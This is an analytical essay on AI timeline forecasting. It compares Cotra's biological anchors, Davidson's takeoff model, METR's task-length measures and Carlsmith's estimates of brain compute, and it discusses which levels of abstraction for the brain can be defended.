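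In 2022 he had tried a different test on Cotra's spreadsheet. He gave the lifetime anchor more weight, dropped the genome anchor, lowered spending and economic growth, slowed the fall in hardware prices and sped up algorithmic progress. The median moved from 2052 to about 2065. Some of these changes make the date earlier and others make it later, so individual changes could have large effects even though the overall shift was small.

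Others had noticed how much the forecast depended on a few inputs. The blogger nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's elaborate model depended mostly on continued hardware progress, and questioned her estimate of algorithmic progress. In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, Marius Hobbhahn kept her general method but changed the inputs, for example by assuming faster algorithmic progress. He thought transformative AI would most likely arrive between 2025 and 2040.

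Growth at the recent rate may not last, because the largest training runs could cost hundreds of billions of dollars soon after 2030. A slowdown would make the choice of anchor more important again. By the end of 2026, effective compute was probably somewhat above 1e30 FLOP in 2020 terms. Reaching the long-horizon anchor from 1e30 would take eight years if effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, but 20 years if it grew 2.5-fold a year.

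### Davidson's model and the move to 2030

*What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (Davidson, 2023) extends Cotra's model by letting AI speed up its own development. It defines AGI as AI that can readily do all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. In the model, as AI takes over more research, algorithms and chips improve faster, which makes more powerful AI affordable. According to Alexander, this change moved the median forecast from 2053 to 2043, and Crox's recalculation with Epoch AI's numbers moved it to 2030.

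Faster growth explains only part of the change. Entering Epoch AI's growth rates into Davidson's model moves full automation of the economy from about 2040 to late 2034. Getting a date between 2028 and 2030 also requires cutting the compute requirement from 1e36 to 2e32 FLOP, measured with 2022 algorithms. The lower figure comes from estimating that the AI systems of late 2024 could do about 2.5 percent of AI research tasks, then judging how much additional effective compute would take them to 100 percent. The requirement therefore still matters a great deal, but this version bases it on what existing AI can do rather than on what a brain does.

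Agreement with current opinion is weak evidence for either forecast. Alexander took comfort that the corrected date, 2030, matches current opinion, but Cotra's original date also matched opinion in 2022. As of December 2026, it is too early to tell whether the corrected forecast is right.

Yudkowsky's record is also mixed. If AI arrives near the dates most people now expect, he was right that the forecast was too late. But he suspected that scaling up the GPT design would stop helping not far beyond GPT-3, and models with the same basic design have since become far more capable. He mentioned "mixture of experts", in which a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, as an example of a technique that could upset Cotra's calculation, though he doubted that it would succeed. DeepSeek and other developers now rely on it. Alexander thinks no change so far has been big enough to break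 Cotra's framework.

### What forecasters measure now

Many recent forecasts use the length of tasks that AI can complete. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, records how long software tasks take skilled people, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In February 2026, that length was close to a full day for the best models. The best models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

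Forecasters still have to decide what task length is enough. The AI Futures team, a forecasting group, guessed that AI would greatly speed up its own development once it could handle tasks of a few weeks to a few months. METR reported in 2025 that task length had been doubling about every seven months. At that rate, choosing a threshold of three months instead of three weeks adds only about 15 months to the forecast. This range is much narrower than the anchors' range, but task length also has a conversion problem, because success on well-defined software tasks may not carry over to a real job.

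Cotra's "horizon" is how much experience each piece of training feedback requires, whereas METR's is how long a task a trained model can complete. Alexander confuses the two when he uses METR's results to rule out Cotra's short-horizon anchor, arguing that models can already do tasks that take people much longer than seconds. If models trained mostly with short horizons can do a day's work, that supports her short-horizon anchor. This evidence is not conclusive, because developers also train models on longer tasks. A better test may come soon, because at recent growth rates the largest training runs should reach 1e31 FLOP in 2020 terms in about 2027.

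Several newer models still include compute, but its link to biology is weaker. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* combines trends in algorithms, investment and hardware much as Cotra did. It uses scaling laws, which describe how a model's errors fall as training compute grows, to estimate the compute required to make a model's long outputs hard to tell from a person's. Davidson kept a small role for biology. To estimate how much more compute AI needs to go from doing some tasks to doing all of them, he weighed seven kinds of evidence, one of which was how animals' behaviour changes with brain size.

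## Which abstraction levels can be defended

The table lists the main comparisons and the effect of changing one choice in each while leaving the others alone.

| Comparison | What is counted | Abstraction level | Conversion factor | Result | Effect of one change, in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retina, scaled up (Moravec) | edge and motion detections | function of small circuits | 100 instructions per detection | 1e14 instructions/s | scale by neurons, not volume: 2 lower |
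| Spikes (Carlsmith) | spikes through synapses | synapse | 1–100 FLOP per spike | 1e13–1e17 FLOP/s | count millisecond steps, not spikes: 3–4 higher |
| Full simulation (Sandberg and Bostrom) | molecules | molecule | 1,000 FLOP per molecule per step | 1e43 FLOP/s | track groups of neurons: 28 lower |
| Memory (Bartol and colleagues' figure) | synapse strengths | synapse | 4.7 bits per synapse | 4.7e14–4.7e15 bits | test what people recall: about 6 lower |
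| A child's sensory data (LeCun) | bytes in the optic nerve | nerve fibre | 20 megabytes per second awake | 1e15 bytes | measure behaviour: 7 lower |
| Lifetime anchor (Cotra) | brain operations over 32 years | whole brain | 1e15 FLOP per second | 1e24 FLOP | use the ends of the spike range: 2 either way |
| Genome as code (Kurzweil) | compressed bytes of DNA | DNA sequence | 25 bytes per line | 1 million lines | keep the whole genome: 1 higher |
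| Genome anchor (Cotra) | bytes of DNA | DNA sequence | one parameter per byte, tested over years | 3e33 FLOP | test for one second: 8 lower |
| Brain-sized network (Cotra) | FLOP/s of a brain | whole brain | 30 FLOP per parameter per second | 3e34 FLOP | use a short or long horizon: 3.5 either way |
| Evolution anchor (Cotra) | nervous systems of worms | whole animal | 1e4 FLOP/s per worm | 1e41 FLOP | count only ancestors: 12 lower; count atoms: 19 higher |

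An exact count doesn't guarantee a stable result. Biologists know the number of bytes in the genome precisely, yet the genome anchor varies by eight orders of magnitude because it also depends on a guess about the speed of feedback. The largest change comes from dividing the same brain into smaller parts.

### Four meanings of "equivalent"

Estimates vary partly because forecasters use the same words for different questions. Carlsmith distinguishes four things people can mean by the FLOP/s "equivalent" to the human brain, and his analogy of the steel bridge and the bricks helps tell them apart.

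We could ask for the fewest FLOP/s that any program would need to perform the brain's tasks, just as a town that wants a brick bridge could ask for the fewest bricks that any design would need to carry the traffic. Studying one bridge shows only that a certain number of bricks is enough. Christiano expected the brain to perform at least some tasks with nearly the greatest possible efficiency, using most of its resources. If he is right, the brain is a better guide to the minimum FLOP/s than the bridge is to the minimum number of bricks, but Carlsmith did not investigate this.

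The town could also ask for a brick bridge that works like the old one, but it would have to decide how similar the two must be. A program could divide its work between two halves, as the brain does between its hemispheres, but do everything within each half as efficiently as possible. It would resemble the brain in one respect, yet could still need little more computation than a program that didn't have to resemble the brain at all. Nick Beckstead, then at Open Philanthropy, suggested a stricter rule, that every state of the program and every change of state must correspond to one in the brain. This rule excludes the program with two halves, but applying it still requires deciding how exact the match must be and which operations count as basic.

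A third question is how many FLOP/s a system that people could actually train or engineer would need to perform the brain's tasks. For forecasting, Carlsmith prefers to ask how many FLOP/s the first human-built systems to perform these tasks will use. But the answer depends on what future training methods will produce, and we can learn little about that by measuring the brain.

Finally, people may be treating the brain as a chip with a rated speed. This requires defining an operation, and the speed depends on the definition, because the brain opens and closes ion channels far more often than it sends spikes through synapses. Carlsmith finds it more promising to ask how many FLOP/s another computer would need to do every task that the best possible programmer could make a machine do. For the V100 chip the answer is 1e14, its real speed, because no programmer can get more out of it. For the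 brain, "programming" could mean teaching a person or adjusting synapses directly, and the two might give very different answers.

Moravec seems to have meant the first. Sandberg and Bostrom needed the second because they wanted to copy a particular brain. Cotra is closest to the third because she allows for the inefficiency of 2020 network designs. A high figure for copying a brain faithfully and a low figure for doing its work can therefore both be right.

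### Marr's three levels

One could choose a single number by asking what it takes to run the brain's algorithm. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels for understanding an information-processing system. The computational level is the problem the system solves and why it solves it. The algorithmic level is how the system represents its inputs and outputs and what steps it takes between them. The implementation level is the physical machinery that carries out those steps. In a chess computer, the three levels are choosing a good move, searching through possible positions, and switching transistors.

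Marr's levels help sort the comparisons. Moravec started from a task the retina performs, which is at the computational level. Researchers who count spikes assume an algorithm built from weighted additions, and those who simulate molecules copy the implementation.

A complicated machine has several algorithmic levels. Carlsmith asks how many FLOP/s it would take to play the video game Donkey Kong "the way the MOS 6502 does it", referring to a microprocessor used in early home computers. A program could reproduce each transistor, each logic gate (a few transistors that combine signals), each adder made of gates, or only the processor's overall design. All of these levels describe the chip correctly, but reproducing them takes very different amounts of computation. In the brain, nobody knows whether ion channels belong to the algorithm or to the hardware below it.

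### Neuroscience on a microprocessor

Even if the brain has a best level of description, the usual experimental methods may not reveal it. They failed on the 6502 microprocessor, which engineers already understand at every level. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) used a simulation that gives the state of every transistor and wire at every moment. Enthusiasts had built the simulation by photographing the chip through a microscope and working out how its 3,510 transistors connect. The paper treated the start-up of three games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) as the chip's "behaviours".

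| Method | Finding | What the chip's design reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping transistors by their connections | several "types" of transistor | there is only one physical type |
| Removing one transistor at a time | 1,560 stopped all three games, 1,565 made no difference, and some stopped only one game | transistors do simple jobs such as addition, and none belongs to a game |
| Relating switching to the picture | a few transistors followed the brightness of the latest pixel | none of those shown was directly related to brightness |
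| Averaging activity by region | rhythms resembling brain waves | the rhythms are by-products |
| Testing whether one region's past predicts another's future | some true influences, but also a false link between two parts of the decoder | the two parts work independently |
| Reducing all activity to six combined signals | matches with the clock and with switching between reading and writing memory | the signals are real, but reveal little about how the chip processes information |

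None of these methods led to the account that engineering students learn, in which the processor fetches an instruction, decodes it and sends numbers to the right circuit. A lack of data can't explain this failure. The chip also produced patterns much like those in brains, so finding such patterns in a brain is poor evidence that neuroscientists have found the right level of abstraction.

The experiment also weakens the argument that a computer might need to track only about ten variables for a local network of neurons. A program that reproduced only the chip's six combined signals could not run Space Invaders.

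Jonas and Kording advise caution in generalising from processors to brains, which are analogue, work in parallel and evolved instead of being designed. Starting three games also uses only part of what the chip can do. Jonas and Kording were looking for an understanding of how the chip works, and a forecaster needs less than that. The simulated chip ran the games because people had copied its wiring and knew how a transistor responds. The simulation didn't depend on knowing what each circuit was for. The experiment therefore gives little reason to doubt that a sufficiently detailed copy of a brain would work, but it does give a reason to doubt that anyone can yet identify a level that would also work with much less computation.

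### Comparing like with like

We have no way to discover the right level, but we can check whether a proposed one meets some basic requirements. One is that both sides of a comparison should be the same kind of quantity. Cotra's lifetime anchor meets this requirement because it compares two total numbers of operations, and Moravec's comparison meets it because it compares two rates. Von Neumann's estimate of memory fails because it treats a flow of information as a stock, and Hinton's comparison of chatbots and people fails because it mixes usable knowledge with capacity. The genome anchor converts a stock of bytes into a total number of operations, which requires an extra assumption about how much experience is needed per byte.

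### Noise and fine detail

A level is easier to defend if changes below it don't change what the system does. The best evidence of this in the brain is its tolerance of noise, such as random shifts in the timing of spikes. In a large brain simulation by Izhikevich and Gerald Edelman, adding one spike among millions completely changed the network's pattern of firing within half a second. Real brains keep working through disturbances of this kind, so what they do can't usually depend on the exact pattern of firing.

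The argument makes it hard to defend simulating single molecules, counting proteins as Thagard does, or counting microtubule states as Tuszynski does. The result for spikes is mixed. Carlsmith guesses that firing rates are enough in many parts of the brain but not all, since some circuits depend on precise timing.

Noise limits how precise a model has to be, but it doesn't show that the model can be simple, because a noisy process can still compute something complicated on average. Some apparent noise may also come from inputs that the experimenters didn't measure. Erik De Schutter, a computational neuroscientist, told Carlsmith it was an open question whether the brain controls the randomness of its synapses in complex ways.

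Sometimes fine detail matters only because it carries out a simple function. Locusts have a neuron that helps them avoid collisions, and researchers think its dendrites and cell body together calculate logarithms, multiply and add. A program could do that arithmetic without copying the cell's electrical behaviour.

For DNA, natural selection has already done a similar test, which favours counting the constrained 8.2 percent instead of the whole genome.

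### Measured and assumed conversions

Some conversions have a fairly firm basis. Two bits per base pair is exact for storage, the estimate of 4.7 bits per synapse came from measurements, and Moravec's 100 instructions per detection came from working programs.

Other conversions rest mainly on judgement: 1 to 100 FLOP per spike, 25 bytes per line of code, one parameter per byte of DNA, and the share of the brain used to recognise pictures. The horizon length is the most damaging case, because nobody has measured it for a system like the one Cotra wanted to predict.

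Even accepted measurements can be wrong. Neuroscientists long believed that the brain had ten glial cells for each neuron, but later counts found roughly one. A tenfold error still matters much less than most of the assumed conversions.

### Agreement between methods

A mistake in one method matters less if separate methods give similar answers. Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computation from counting spikes is 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s. Scaling up from Moravec's retina estimate gives 1e12 to 1e15 FLOP/s, and an estimate based on image recognition gives 1e13 to 3e17 FLOP/s. These ranges overlap, but the methods aren't fully independent, because the highest retina figure depends on the number of synapses, which the spike count also uses.

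The communication estimate in AI Impacts' *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity* has the same problem, because it also starts from spikes through synapses.

Image recognition is a more useful check because it starts from a working program. An estimate well above 1e17 FLOP/s requires assuming that human-level recognition takes a thousand times the program's computation but uses only 1 percent of the primary visual cortex. Both assumptions are possible but fairly extreme, so Carlsmith takes this as weak evidence that his range isn't far too low.

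Training estimates agree much less, since the lifetime and evolution anchors differ by 14 orders of magnitude. Memory estimates also disagree, mainly because recall tests and synapse counts measure different things.

### Enough or required

Most compute figures for running a brain-like system are estimates of how much would be enough. Carlsmith points out that this is generally easier to show than how much is required, because one adequate design is sufficient proof, while showing that an amount is required means ruling out every design that uses less.

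The energy limit on the brain is an exception only if the brain's operations are sufficiently like FLOP. Otherwise, the limit on erasing bits doesn't cap the FLOP/s needed to match the brain. Another version of the bridge analogy illustrates this. Suppose each brick needs a pound of mortar and the old bridge took at most 100,000 pounds. If the old bridge is brick, 100,000 bricks are enough to build another. If it is steel, we can't infer from the amount of mortar how many bricks would match it.

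A working AI system is better evidence about compute requirements than a biological comparison, at least for the tasks the system can do. DeepSeek-V3 writes software using about 4e12 FLOP/s, so that work doesn't require 1e15 FLOP/s. Whether a given amount of training compute is enough also depends on the training method, since several models have used more than the lifetime anchor without transforming the economy.

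### Starting from simple models or from biology

Evidence hasn't settled how much detail a model of the brain needs, so the answer depends heavily on who has to prove their case. Some researchers start from simple, somewhat successful models and ask for evidence that more detail is necessary. Carlsmith gives Markus Meister, who studies the retina, as an example. Others start from the complexity of real cells and ask for evidence that each simplification is safe. Stephen Larson of OpenWorm thinks estimates should use the most conservative case while the necessary level of detail remains uncertain.

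Supporters of simple models can point to good predictions. In 2007 Dong Song and colleagues used incoming spikes to predict the spikes of cells in a rat's hippocampus during a memory task, with about 95 percent accuracy. In 2003 Panayiota Poirazi and colleagues found that a two-layer network explained 94 percent of the variation in a detailed model neuron's responses, compared with 82 percent for a single-layer network. Artificial networks also perform difficult tasks with very simple units, and engineers can often replace one type of unit with another. Christiano adds that it is hard to name any computation for which the Hodgkin–Huxley model is a more useful building block than simpler units.

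Those who start from biology reply that the successes of simple models may be a biased sample, since researchers publish the cases that these models can handle. A good score can also hide a serious failure. Someone could predict the volume, pauses and turn-taking of a conversation quite well without being able to produce one meaningful sentence, and a model of the retina could match most spikes but miss those that signal a tiger in the bushes. Models are also unlikely to include processes that neuroscientists' instruments cannot record. And evolution has produced some very efficient machinery. By one estimate, cells build proteins from genetic instructions using only about ten times the minimum energy that physics allows.

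The first of these replies can be partly answered. Simple models may have done best near the senses because scientists can control the inputs and measure the outputs there, rather than because the cells are simpler. But no one has shown this for the rest of the brain.

Carlsmith also separates how neuroscientists should work from what forecasters should expect today. A neuroscientist may need a very detailed model to find out which details can be left out, even while expecting that most can. For forecasting, the case for simple models seems stronger, because noise makes the finest detail an unlikely basis for behaviour and there is no natural point at which to stop adding detail. That case is weaker for dendrites and learning, where the extra detail could plausibly add several orders of magnitude to the compute estimate. Larson's approach makes more sense for someone who must be sure that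 the computer they buy is big enough.

### The case against using any level

Yudkowsky and others reject biological comparisons for AI altogether because engineered systems need not work like living ones. Brains had to grow from a small genome, repair themselves, fit inside a skull and run on little energy. They are made of slow, unreliable parts, and evolution could only modify existing designs. Engineers have none of these restrictions. Multiplying two 32-bit numbers in one's head takes a huge amount of neural activity, but a computer does it in one operation.

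The objection is strong against using the brain to estimate the minimum amount needed or to set a date. It is weaker against using the brain to estimate a sufficient amount, since that argument doesn't depend on the machine resembling the brain.

For some tasks, artificial neural networks and brains resemble each other. Networks trained to recognise pictures develop detectors for edges and curves like those in the visual cortex. Their internal activity could predict about half of the explainable variation in how neurons in several visual areas of monkeys respond. In 2019 researchers used such a network to design images that made some of these neurons fire beyond their natural rates. There may be only a few efficient ways to recognise objects, and evolution and training may both find them. Nobody knows whether this is also true of reasoning or planning.

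### A level for each question

No single level is best for everything that forecasters want to know.

| Question | Level with the best support | Estimate | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of running | spikes through synapses, checked against the function of circuits | 1e13–1e17 FLOP/s | how much a better program could save |
| Cost of training | brain operations over a lifetime | 1e22–1e26 FLOP | the starting design that evolution supplied |
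| Complexity of the design | constrained DNA | 22–112 million bytes | the cell's machinery and the search for the design |
| Remembered facts | tests of recall | about 1e9 bits | skills, and whatever the tests miss |
| Memory capacity | synapse strengths | 4.7e14–4.7e15 bits | how much of it the brain uses |

The support is weakest for training, because a lifetime's total computation applies only to a learner that starts with something as good as a newborn's brain. The evolution anchor includes the computation that produced that brain, but also a great deal of irrelevant computation.

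Speed and memory estimates also have to describe the same system before they can be combined. Combining the speed estimate from spikes with the memory estimate from recall tests would give a computer with 1e15 FLOP/s and 125 megabytes of memory. That is too little memory for the computation, because each operation in the spike count adds a synaptic weight, and storing all those weights takes at least 59 terabytes.
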